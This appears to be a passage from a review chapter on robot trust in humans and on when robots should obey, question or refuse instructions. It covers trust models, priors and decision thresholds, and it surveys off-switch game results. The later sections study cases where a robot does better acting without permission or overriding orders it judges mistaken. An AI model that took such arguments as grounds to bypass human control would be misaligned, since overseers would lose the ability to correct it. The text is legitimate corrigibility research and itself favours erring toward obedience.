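Vinanzi and colleagues reported the same maximum of 0.75 when they built a network from 10,000 helpful episodes, and a minimum of 0.25 for 10,000 misleading ones. They used these values as the ends of a trust scale from −1 to 1. They describe the values as probabilities that the informant will give correct advice, but with smoothing that probability would be at most 0.67, so the figures better fit the robot's choice of where to search.

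Counting correct and incorrect suggestions directly would avoid the limit. With the same correction, six correct suggestions give a probability of (6 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.875 that the next one is correct, and 10,000 give almost 1. The difference doesn't matter in the sticker game, where the robot only needs to know which position is more likely. But a robot that used this network at work would never carry out an instruction if it had to be at least 80% sure the instruction was correct.

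### Adding intention reading

A person can also fail at a task without giving any advice. Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021) combined trust with intention reading in *The collaborative mind*, inferring a person's goal from her posture and gaze direction. A robot arm and a person sit at a table with four coloured blocks, two on each side. The person builds a line by taking blocks alternately from the left and the right, which allows 8 of the 24 possible orders. She first demonstrates each of the eight lines once. The robot later watches her place the first blocks, predicts which line she has in mind, and helps her finish it.

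The robot's opinion of a person H is

O(H) = (n_p − n_n) / (n_p + n_n)

where n_p is the number of positive episodes, in which the person built towards a valid line, and n_n is the number of negative ones. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is the count model of trust on a different scale, with equal weights for successes and failures, so an opinion of 0.6 corresponds to a success rate of 0.8. The robot trusts the person if the score is zero or higher.

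If the robot trusts the person, it hands over the next blocks whether or not the line follows the rule. If the score falls below zero, it hands them over only when the line follows the rule. When the line breaks the rule, the robot places the blocks itself in an order it considers correct and explains what was wrong.

The COVID-19 lockdown prevented the researchers from testing this on a physical robot, so they simulated it with error rates from their earlier experiments. Each simulated person played 100 rounds, and those with random behaviour played several sets of 100. The robot usually started with four positive episodes. The table compares its success rate with that of an earlier version that had no trust model and never corrected anyone.

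| Simulated person | Without trust model | With trust model |
|---|---|---|
| H1: always wrong | 0 | 0.97 |
| H2: right 50 times, then wrong 50 times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H3: wrong 50 times, then right 50 times | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| H4: right 50% of the time, at random | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| H5: right 80% of the time, at random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| H6: right 20% of the time, at random | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| H7: like H5, but the robot starts with distrust | 0.80 | 0.81 |

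Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Four positive episodes should give an opinion of 1, but Vinanzi and colleagues report a starting value of 0.4. By their formula, H1 would also have to fail five times before the robot stopped trusting him, so the success rate with him couldn't exceed 0.95. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall pattern.

H2 is the most worrying case. After 50 correct rounds, the robot has 54 positive episodes in its memory and an opinion of 1. H2 then fails 50 times in a row, and the robot helps him finish every wrong line. Its opinion is still slightly positive afterward, at 4/104 or about 0.04, and it would need five more failures to start distrusting him. If the robot multiplied its old counts by 0.9 before each update, to mimic how a person might forget, its opinion would become negative after seven failures.

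The score also doesn't measure how firm the robot's opinion is. Vinanzi and colleagues write that the opinion changes more easily when the score is close to zero, but how easily it changes depends on the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures. After one success and no failures, the score is 1, and two failures make it negative. After 60 successes and 40 failures, the score is only 0.2, but it takes 21 failures in a row to make it negative.

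The success rate rose by an average of 0.33 across the seven simulated people. This average depends heavily on whom the researchers chose to simulate, because five of the seven fail at least half the time. For H5 and H7, who are right 80% of the time and are probably more like a real colleague, the success rate barely rose. The robot came to trust H5 and then let all of his mistakes through.

The comparison doesn't include a robot that steps in whenever the line breaks the rule, regardless of trust. In this game the robot knows the rule and can see the blocks, so such a robot would probably have succeeded at least 95% of the time with everyone, including H2. Trust only makes the robot ignore mistakes it can see. Ignoring them could be useful if corrections annoyed people or slowed them down, but the simulation measured neither.

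It also counted any valid line as a success, even if it wasn't the one the person wanted. It treated deliberate and accidental failures alike, so the opinion score doesn't separate lies from mistakes, which the sticker network was meant to do.

### Other ways to estimate a person's reliability

Most other models of robot trust in people also do not try to infer hidden beliefs. A 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues found 40 studies of robots trusting humans, 17 of which used the person's task performance as an input. In a 2017 model by Mahani and Wang, for example, a person and a robot each plan a route to a goal, and the level of trust determines whose route the robot follows.

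Some models use evidence that doesn't depend on success. A 2021 model by Alhaji and colleagues bases trust on how predictable a person is, so that a robot can reach its target without colliding with her. Predictability isn't the same as reliability, though. The tricker in the sticker game is perfectly predictable, so a robot could plan around his behaviour even though it should never believe him.

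Other models estimate capability, which is how likely a person is to complete a given task. Ali and colleagues' 2022 model compares each agent's capabilities with what a task requires, then assigns the task to either the human or the robot. Neither the sticker network nor the opinion score distinguishes between tasks. The review gives the example of a person who often drops dishes while setting a table with a robot. The robot could offer to carry the dishes and leave the cutlery to her, but a robot that trusts her equally on every task might take over both.

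Of the 101 papers in the review, 55 tested their models only in simulation and 30 only in the real world. Patacchiola and Cangelosi tested a later model on a physical humanoid robot, the iCub. The model combined Bayesian networks with a neural network, and the task involved learning the names of objects.

### From stickers to instructions at work

The Pepper experiment shows that a physical robot can recognise people, remember what each of them told it, and change how it responds to them after six episodes. But the helper was always right and the tricker always wrong, which made them as easy as possible to tell apart. A robot in a workplace may need to distinguish a colleague who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 99% of the time, which takes far more evidence. After 20 correct instructions in a row, a person's error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence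 level. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 correct instructions in a row.

The sticker game also has only two positions, so a consistent tricker is as informative as a helper. If a tricker points to one of ten shelves in a warehouse, the robot learns only that the item is on one of the other nine.

In the game, the robot learns whether the advice was correct no matter which position it searches. At work, whether it learns this often depends on whether it follows the instruction. If a worker tells a robot to avoid a corridor because the floor is wet, and the robot takes another route, it never sees the floor and can't add a success or a failure to her record. A robot that refuses instructions from someone it distrusts may also never see evidence that would restore its trust. The block-building robot avoids this problem because the person always places the first blocks.

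The block game has a fixed rule, so the robot can tell a right line from a wrong one. But a supervisor may have a good reason to break a usual rule, as when she tells the robot to leave a pallet in an aisle because a lorry is about to collect it. A robot that scored her like a block builder would record a failure and trust her less, although she had information that it lacked. The robot needs a way to record that her instruction turned out to be right, whether or not it should have refused.

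A record of this kind also documents an employee's performance. Vinanzi and colleagues' review recommends that people know when a robot is evaluating them, and that designers make its judgements explainable and open to challenge. A list of episodes makes those judgements easier to explain and challenge than a single score does, because a worker can point to the entry for the pallet and explain why she left it there.

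## How is the starting value of trust chosen, and how long does it matter?

On a new colleague's first day, a robot has no record of her instructions and hasn't seen how she behaves around it, so its estimates of her reliability and of her trust in it come entirely from the prior. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which concerns agents that provide services to each other, calls this the cold-start problem.

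### Level and strength

A prior has a level, which is the estimate before any evidence, and a strength, which is how little new evidence changes that estimate. In the count model of trust, the level is the mean α / (α + β) and the strength is the total α + β. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both start at 0.5. If each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, eight successes and two failures change them to Beta(10, 4) and Beta(28, 22), with means of about 0.71 and 0.56.

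The new mean is a weighted average of the starting level m₀ and the observed success rate s:

mean = (n₀ m₀ + n s) / (n₀ + n)

The prior makes up n₀/(n₀ + n) of the estimate, where n₀ is the strength of the prior and n is the number of events since. After ten events, that share is 4/14 (29%) for Beta(2, 2) and 40/50 (80%) for Beta(20, 20). It falls to 10% after nine times n₀ events, which is 36 events for Beta(2, 2) and 360 for Beta(20, 20). Those 360 events take 18 working days at twenty tasks a day, but almost seven years at one task a week.

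Where successes and failures have weights other than 1, as in Guo and Yang's model, the strength only has meaning relative to those weights.

### Even spreads and questionnaires

The simplest prior is an even spread, Beta(1, 1), which gives every level of trust the same probability. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), which deals with people's preferences rather than trust, follows the common rule of estimating the prior from population data if they exist and using an uninformed prior otherwise. Even an uninformed prior like Beta(1, 1) has a level of 0.5 and a strength of 2. For a robot that judges instructions, it implies that a newcomer's first instruction is as likely to be wrong as right, which is a strange assumption about a trained worker.

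Another way to set the starting value of a person's trust in the robot is to ask them. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, suggest a short survey before a routine mission, but caution that people may understand the same question differently.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, used a questionnaire to set the starting trust of 15 people who worked with a chatbot on hiring, financial or legal tasks. They converted each answer on a seven-point scale into a number from 0 to 1 and took the average as the person's starting trust. They then compared it with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, which started at the underlying language model's score of 0.925 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a person's trust was more than 0.06 to 0.08 below this estimate, depending on the task, the system labelled it "under-trust".

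A participant would have needed an average answer above 6 out of 7 to avoid the label of under-trust. All 15 sessions therefore began with that label, before the chatbot had answered any questions. Ding and colleagues recognise this as a design fault, since a general test score isn't evidence about the task at hand.

A questionnaire of this kind also measures only the level of trust, not its strength. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found a way to measure strength too. They asked 240 people how likely a simulated AI assistant was to answer correctly, and what their estimate would become if its next answer was right, or if it was wrong. In the count model, the gap between the two revised estimates equals 1 / (n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the strength. Someone who starts at 60% and would move to 68% after a right answer or 48%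 after a wrong one has a gap of 0.20, and so a strength of 4. Someone who would move only to 61% or 58.5% has a strength of about 40.

The assistant then helped with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90%, in an order that varied between participants. People with a greater general tendency to trust automation started with higher expectations, so a questionnaire can help predict them. But people also carried beliefs over between tasks: a belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, even though the assistant's accuracy had changed.

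Within a task, participants changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes for the strength they had reported. At that rate, someone who started at Beta(2, 2) would reach about 0.61 after eight successes and two failures, instead of the 0.71 given by Bayes' rule. People may learn slowly from evidence, or they may overestimate in advance how much one answer would sway them. In either case, a robot that relied on the reported strength would underestimate how long the starting value matters.

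### Learning from earlier users

Guo and Yang's method of learning from earlier users involves two priors. The starting counts α₀ and β₀ are a prior for one person's trust. A second prior, P(θ), describes how the starting counts and the weights for success and failure vary from person to person, where θ stands for all four numbers. For a new person, the method picks the θ that maximises

Σ log Beta(tᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) + log P(θ)

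The sum has one term for each trust rating tᵢ she has given, and it is larger when the model's curves fit those ratings. The last term favours values that were common among earlier users, and its influence shrinks with each rating she gives. If she stops giving ratings, the robot keeps updating her trust after each success or failure, but no longer learns how she differs from other people.

In data from people who supervised simulated drones, α₀ was on average larger than β₀, so most participants began with a favourable view. Guo and Yang treated the four numbers as independent because they had data from so few people. The numbers are probably related, because someone whose ratings closely follow the model's predictions will tend to have large values for all four, since larger counts make the curves narrower. Assuming independence makes odd combinations seem too likely, such as large starting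 counts with tiny weights, which would describe a person whose trust hardly ever changes.

A prior estimated from earlier users also depends on what those users experienced before their trust was first measured. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* gives a 0.94 probability that a person starts with low trust, based on pooled data from 16 people. The paper suggests the participants' age and the failures they saw in practice trials as possible reasons. Their median age was 35, so the failures seem the more likely cause. If so, the 0.94 applies to people who have just watched a robot fail and would be a poor starting value for anyone else.

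### Four invented episodes

A designer can also choose the starting value directly. The block-building robot that Vinanzi and colleagues simulated in 2021 starts with most partners as if it had already seen four good episodes with them. These episodes replace the robot's own memories, which would all be good because it has worked only with its teacher, whom it always trusts.

The robot's reported starting opinion of 0.4 doesn't match the published formula and probably comes from the trust scale in the 2019 sticker study. If four truthful episodes are split evenly between the two positions, with the smoothing that reproduces the 2019 results, that network gives a 0.60 probability that the informant will point to the right place, which is exactly 0.4 on the 2019 scale. Under the count formula, the robot starts with the most favourable opinion possible, rather than the mildly favourable one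 that 0.4 suggests. But the opinion's strength is low, so five failures in a row are enough to end the robot's trust.

The starting level of trust made little difference in the simulations. With a partner who was right 80% of the time, the robot succeeded about equally often over 100 rounds whether it started with four good episodes or four bad ones. Vinanzi and colleagues conclude that real experience gradually replaces the initial "prejudice".

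Simple arithmetic supports this. Such a partner averages 0.6 more good episodes than bad per round, so he needs about seven rounds to cancel four bad episodes. Seven rounds of distrust barely affect an average over 100 rounds, but they would take up most of a ten-round visit. With 40 invented bad episodes, the distrust would last about 67 rounds, but the simulations never varied this number.

### Building a stranger's network from memory

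The humanoid robot in the 2019 study uses its own history to build a network for a stranger. Vinanzi and colleagues wanted memories to fade with time, but surprises and betrayals to last longer than routine events. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The robot gives each stored episode an importance, v = |I − H| / (Δt + 1). I is the information in the episode, −log₂ of its probability, which is larger for rarer events. H is the entropy of that informant's record, or the average information per episode. Δt is the age of the memory.
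2. It drops the episode if v is at most 0.005. It keeps one copy if v is at most 0.3, two if v is at most 0.6, and three if v is higher.
3. It draws five episodes from all the copies by a form of weighted random sampling.
4. For each of the five, it adds a mirror image, with the sticker at the other position and the advice equally honest or dishonest. This prevents a bias towards one position.
5. It fills in the stranger's probability tables from these ten episodes.

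In an invented example, an informant told the truth nine times and lied once, and all ten episodes are equally old. The lie's information content differs from the average by 2.85 bits, and each truth's by 0.32. After five time steps, the importance of the lie is 2.85 / 6, or 0.48, so the robot makes two copies of it. Each truth has an importance of 0.05, so the robot keeps one copy of each. The lie now accounts for two of eleven copies, or 18%, although it was 10% of the original record.

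The distortion gets much worse with time. The robot forgets the nine truths after 63 time steps but remembers the lie until step 570. In between, its only memory of a largely honest person is the one time she lied, and if it had met nobody else, it would distrust the next stranger. With a habitual liar, the robot forgets the lies first and remembers the single honest answer for longer.

The formula also works poorly for perfectly consistent people. If a helper always tells the truth and the sticker is at each position equally often, every episode contains exactly the average amount of information, so its importance is zero and the robot forgets it. Yet in simulations where the robot met groups of eight informants, ranging from all helpers to all trickers, it tended to trust strangers after meeting a mostly helpful group and to distrust them after meeting a mostly deceptive one. The software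 therefore probably calculates importance differently from the published formula.

The number of sampled episodes sets the strength of the prior, because the stranger's real episodes are added to the same counts. Vinanzi and colleagues note that too few sampled episodes would make the robot gullible and too many would make it stubborn. If all the sampled episodes are good, the stranger loses the robot's trust after three lies when there are two sampled episodes, 11 lies when there are ten, and 101 lies when there are a hundred. "Gullible" here means easily swayed in either direction. A robot whose sample consists of two bad episodes, for example, would trust a tricker after three honest answers.

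They settled on ten because it is even, avoids both extremes, and gave a local minimum in the average entropy of the resulting networks. But entropy measures how undecided a network is, not how often it is right about a stranger. A better guide would be how much people differ from each other. If their reliability has a mean m and a standard deviation d, the matching Beta prior has a strength of

n₀ = m(1 − m) / d² − 1

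Suppose earlier colleagues were right 90% of the time on average. If their accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the strength should be 35, because each new colleague is likely to resemble the others. If the standard deviation was 15 points, the strength should be only 3. In the sticker game, where half the informants are perfect helpers and half are perfect trickers, the formula gives a strength of zero, so the robot should ignore its history and judge a stranger by the first piece of advice it can check.

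### Swift trust in an emergency

In an emergency, firefighters may have to rely on a robot they have never seen before, without time for a questionnaire or much experience with it. Researchers call the provisional trust that lets such a team start work "swift trust". According to Webb and Hunt, it depends partly on information people bring with them, such as stereotypes about a category or occupation, certificates, and the reputation of the organisation that provides the robot. Appearance and a person's general tendency to trust also affect it.

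Webb and Hunt propose that each robot maintain two Bayesian networks, one for its trust in its teammates and one for their trust in it. Reputation could be one of the nodes. In an invented example, 60% of reliable rescuers and 20% of unreliable ones hold a certain certificate. If the robot's prior probability that a stranger is reliable is 0.80, seeing the certificate raises it to 0.92.

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 22 people in a former department store in Bristol. Twenty were members of the public, one was a police officer and one was a firefighter. Each searched a large room for simulated gas leaks with two wheeled robots, and had to call a robot over to finish some of the checks. Experimenters steered the robots without the participants' knowledge. For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding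 for three minutes.

Trust after the mission was significantly lower in the group with the interruption. This group also sent the robots about 35 messages, compared with 12 in the other group. In interviews, some people said that trust could recover once the robots responded again, though one said it would be only "half trust".

The interviews also indicate where the starting trust came from. One participant assumed that the university would not have used a machine it expected to fail. Another had confidence in the engineers and thought the robots looked like well-made Mars rovers, while a third dismissed them as toys. These comments fit the theory of swift trust, but they don't show how much each source contributes. The experiment varied only communication, not the robots' appearance, reputation or certification. Participants also filled in the first trust survey after a demonstration in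 which a robot had helped them, so the starting value already included some experience.

Participants completed only four or five joint tasks with the robots. In the count model, a prior with a strength of ten would still make up about two thirds of the estimate after so few tasks. The starting value therefore matters much more here than in a factory where people work with the same robot for months.

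### Judging newcomers by other people

One objection to these priors, as the word "prejudice" suggests, is that they can be unfair. A robot that other people have tricked will doubt an honest newcomer. If the prior depends on a category such as occupation or age, the robot will judge everyone in that category by how some of them behaved.

A robot has to start with some prior about newcomers. An even spread is an assumption too, and a worse one than a prior learned from experience if most people are reliable. Such a learned prior should lead to fewer mistakes about strangers on average, as long as they resemble the people the robot has already met. The robot's initial prejudice about a stranger will also fade.

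These replies are correct, but they concern averages and the long run, while the burden of distrust falls on one person at the start. An honest partner of the block-building robot may have to put up with about seven rounds of unnecessary supervision because of how other people behaved. In jobs where the robot never checks the advice it ignores, she might never overcome its distrust.

A low strength limits the harm, and so does giving people the benefit of the doubt, as the block-building robot does when good and bad episodes are equal in number. But the robot will then also trust some people it shouldn't, which matters more if their mistakes could injure someone. Where possible, the robot should use evidence about the newcomer herself. In *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, a new agent can draw on its experience of doing the same task for others. Similarly,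 a certificate is fairer than a stereotype because its holder had to earn it. But if a person's record follows her from job to job, an old failure can still reduce trust in her long after she has improved.

### Testing the choice of prior

Few of these studies test how much their results depend on the prior. Guo and Yang varied the amount of training and the gap between ratings but didn't compare their prior with another, such as a uniform one, so it is unclear how much of their model's accuracy comes from the data on earlier users and how much from the new person's regular ratings. Ding and colleagues say they didn't test how sensitive their results are to the weights they chose for evidence about the chatbot.

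In 2019, Vinanzi and colleagues varied the robot's history and the number of sampled episodes, though they judged that number only by entropy. In 2021, they compared opposite starting levels of trust. Biswas and colleagues planned three ways of handling unusable answers about strength, to check whether their estimate of how fast people learn depended on which one they used.

A more useful test would measure how long two reasonable priors lead to different decisions. Suppose a robot relies on an adviser only once its estimate of her reliability reaches 0.6, and she is right 80% of the time. The robot would typically begin to rely on her after about two pieces of advice with a Beta(2, 2) prior, but after about twenty with a Beta(20, 20) prior.

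## When should a robot follow an instruction it thinks is wrong?

A cut-off for relying on someone, such as the 0.6 in the adviser example, should follow from how bad it would be to obey a wrong instruction and how bad it would be to refuse a correct one.

### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

In the invented network of an instruction and a warning, the person is reliable with probability 0.80, and the warning lowers the probability that her instruction is correct from 0.86 to 0.47. Suppose that obeying a correct instruction is worth 10, obeying a wrong one costs 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the instruction is correct with probability p, the expected value of obeying is

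10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Obeying has a positive expected value only if p, the probability that the instruction is correct, is above two thirds. In general, the threshold is the loss from obeying a wrong instruction divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from obeying a correct one. Here it is 20 / (20 + 10). Before the warning, obeying has an expected value of 5.8, so the robot obeys. After the warning, the expected value is −6.0, so the robot refuses.

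More trust in the person can reverse the refusal, but only if the trust is very high:

| Prior probability that the person is reliable | Instruction is correct, after the warning | Expected value of obeying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.47 | −6.0 | refuse |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.6 | refuse |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.4 | obey |

The decision changes at a prior of about 0.963. Three instructions that prove correct would raise the robot's prior from 0.80 to 0.965. The increase is this fast because the network allows only two kinds of people, one right 95% of the time and the other 50%, and a few correct instructions make the second kind unlikely.

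Trust in the person also has a limited effect. Even a person known to be reliable gives a wrong instruction 5% of the time, so after a warning the probability that her instruction is correct can't exceed 0.73. If the penalty for obeying a wrong instruction were 30 instead of 20, the threshold for obeying would be 0.75, and the robot would refuse after a warning however much it trusted her.

### Asking first

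After one warning, refusing is better than obeying, but it is still a mistake 47% of the time. The robot could instead ask the person to check the instruction. Suppose the delay reduces the value by 4 and the check always reveals whether the instruction is correct. The robot then obeys only correct instructions, for an expected value of 10p − 4. Asking is better than refusing if p is above 0.4, and better than obeying at once if p is below 0.8. The robot therefore obeys when there is no warning, asks after one warning, and refuses after a second independent warning, which lowers p to 0.11.

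A person's answer is rarely that informative, because someone who has made a mistake may repeat it. Suppose she confirms a correct instruction 95% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. After one warning, her confirmation raises the probability that the instruction is correct from 0.47 to 0.74, which is enough for the robot to obey. But her answer is now worth only about 1.2, less than the 4 the robot loses by asking, so it shouldn't ask. If she confirmed wrong instructions half the time, her confirmation would raise the probability only to 0.63. The robot would refuse whatever she answered, so it would have no reason to ask.

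### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a similar choice with the roles reversed. The robot proposes an action, and the person can stop it by switching the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it is uncertain how much utility U the action would bring her. It has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U.
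- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational person who knows U, the action's value to her, lets the action go ahead only if it benefits her. Waiting for her decision gives her U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting is never worse than always acting or always switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, if the robot assigns a 0.86 probability to an action being worth 10 and a 0.14 probability to it being worth −20, acting has an expected value of 5.8 and waiting has 8.6. If the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, the values are 9.7 and 9.9, so waiting is still slightly better.

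The argument depends on the person's use of the off switch being evidence that the robot's action is bad for her. A rational person presses the switch only in that case, so the robot loses nothing by leaving her in control. If she pressed it at random, waiting for her decision would have no advantage, and the robot would do better to choose for itself between acting and switching off.

Human error weakens this result, especially when the robot is confident. Suppose the person in the same example makes the wrong decision with some fixed probability. If the robot is 86% confident, waiting is still its best option as long as she errs less than about 25% of the time, but if it is 99% confident, she must err less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch,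 because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

They also derive a formula for a more realistic kind of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong but often get trivial ones wrong. The person lets the action go ahead with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more error. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

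Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope measures how strongly her decision responds to the value of the action. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the expected loss if she overruled the robot at random. With μ = 1, β = 1 and σ = 1, Δ is about −0.13, so the robot should act without waiting. If σ is 2 instead, Δ is about 0.21, so the robot should wait.

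Later work extends the result to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot belief and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

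Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its usefulness, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The advantage of waiting also depends on the person knowing at least as much as the robot. In the warning network, the person may not know about the warning. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that when each side has information the other lacks, a robot may do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational.

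In one example, an assistant program has to delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks permission only for new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant knows that old code can't do much damage, but the person has to make the same decision for both kinds of code.

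If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in every case, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a robot can always leave the decision to a rational person if it can communicate everything it has observed. So a robot that asks about an instruction should also report the warning that made it doubtful. But in some cases, a limited message makes the best robot wait less often.

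The proofs assume that the person's decision takes no time or effort. A robot that stopped to ask before every movement would interrupt the person hundreds of times a day, so it needs a threshold for when to wait for a decision as well as one for when to obey.

### Can a robot know better than the order?

A long series of orders reveals what a person usually wants, even though any single order might be a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences.

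In their model, each possible action has features, such as how long it takes or how much noise it makes. The person's preferences are weights θ on these features, and the value of an action is the weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights. In each round she orders an action, choosing action a with probability proportional to e^(value of a / β). She tends to order good actions, but makes more mistakes when β is larger. The robot sees the features and the order, updates its estimate of the weights, and chooses an action. Estimating preferences from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

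Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the robot does what a person orders. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra value, on average, that she gets compared with a robot that always obeys. The best robot averages the weights under its posterior and chooses the action with the highest value for those averages. Its advantage is never negative, because it can always choose the ordered action and departs from the order only when the evidence favours another. This robot always obeys if and only if the person never makes mistakes. If she makes mistakes, a designer who insists on full obedience gives up some of the value the robot could provide.

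The simulations used ten actions, ten features and a β of 2. The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the orders it had received most probable. It gained an advantage over the obedient robot, and as it learned, its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person made more errors, the robot learned more slowly but ended with a larger advantage.

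### When the robot's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot's model includes every feature the person cares about. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to take samples to laboratory A 80% of the time and to laboratory B the rest of the time. If A is always correct and the orders to go to B are mistakes, a robot that learns to always go to A is always right, while an obedient robot is right 80% of the time. But if urgent samples belong in B and the robot's model leaves out urgency, the obedient robot is always right and the other robot takes every urgent sample to the wrong place. The robot's record of orders is the same in both cases, so more orders wouldn't help it tell which case it is in.

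In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. They conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the weights. A robot that uses maximum likelihood follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The theoretically best robot may refuse it, because its prior can outweigh a single order. The maximum likelihood robot also takes the same actions if it misjudges how error-prone the person is (β), because a wrong β rescales all the weights without changing which action ranks highest. The theoretically best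 robot lacks this protection, so maximum likelihood may be safer in practice.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to discover that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any weights could explain each one separately. Suppose the robot's only feature is the weight of a box, and a person picks the second heaviest of three. No preference for heavy or light boxes explains her choice, so the robot's model is probably missing something. If too many orders have no explanation, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

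However, the check works only for simple models. With ten actions whose features vary at random, a robot with nine features can find weights that explain any single order, so it would never detect that a tenth feature was missing. The nurse's robot has a similar problem, since a preference for B explains any one order to go to B.

### Should a robot err towards obedience?

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, even if they should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, because a wrong model tends to make a robot too disobedient. This is reasonable even though a robot can provably do better than one that obeys every order literally, since nobody has a complete model of what a person wants.

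But their simulations have no catastrophes. Every action's value comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, so wrongly obeying an order does about as much harm as wrongly refusing one. In the warning example, always obeying after a warning would lose 6 per instruction on average. The robot in that example can treat possible faults in its own model as another uncertainty. If the sensor is broken, the warning carries no information and the instruction is correct with probability 0.86. The robot should obey only if it thinks the sensor is at least 51% likely to be broken, so a general suspicion that its model might be wrong isn't enough.

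The possible losses also explain why a robot should obey some orders much more readily than others. If obeying a justified order to stop prevents a loss of 20, and stopping for no reason loses 1, the robot should obey when the probability that the order is right exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. It should then stop even if it is fairly sure that the person is mistaken. If obeying an order to go ahead gains 10 when the order is right and loses 200 when it is wrong, the threshold is about 95%, and the robot should hesitate even without a warning. Erring towards obedience therefore makes sense for orders to stop and for mistakes that someone can easily undo, but not for an order to drive a forklift through a doorway where someone may be standing.

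### Reasons for refusing that aren't about probability

An instruction can be perfectly clear and the person entirely reliable, and the robot may still have a reason to refuse. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should answer before it accepts an instruction to do X:

1. Does it know how to do X?
2. Is it physically able to do X?
3. Can it do X right now, given its other goals?
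4. Does its social role oblige it to do X for this person?
5. Would X violate any norm?

These checks were programmed as logical rules for a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot must do what a supervisor asks, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. It may decline anything that could harm someone, including itself. When a person told the robot to walk forward while it stood at the edge of a table, it detected the drop with its sonar and refused, saying there was no support ahead. After the person promised to catch it, the robot obeyed the next order to walk.

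The robot's rules contain no estimate of whether the person's promise to catch it was true. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017), Briggs and Scheutz call the robot credulous and note that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. A record of the person's reliability would help the robot judge the promise. If walking off the table is worth 1 when the person catches the robot and −100 when it falls, the robot should step forward only if it is more than 99% sure of being caught.

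Probability estimates also can't replace the question about roles. In the same article, a robot is looking after an elderly woman who has fallen asleep on a park bench, and a passing prankster tells it to fetch him a pizza. The robot may know for certain that he wants one, but he has no authority to send it away. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, describes a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot tears one from the neighbour's fence. The instruction was fine, but the robot wrongly assumed that it gave permission to take anyone's property.

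A designer could try to include all of this in the decision table, perhaps by assigning a large penalty to leaving the woman alone. The robot would then make the right choice, but a negative expected value is a poor explanation for a refusal. Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot must represent its principles explicitly so that it can cite them when it refuses. The person can then correct a misunderstanding or withdraw the order. A designer could combine the two approaches by using rules to exclude what the robot may not do for this person and expected values to choose among the remaining options.

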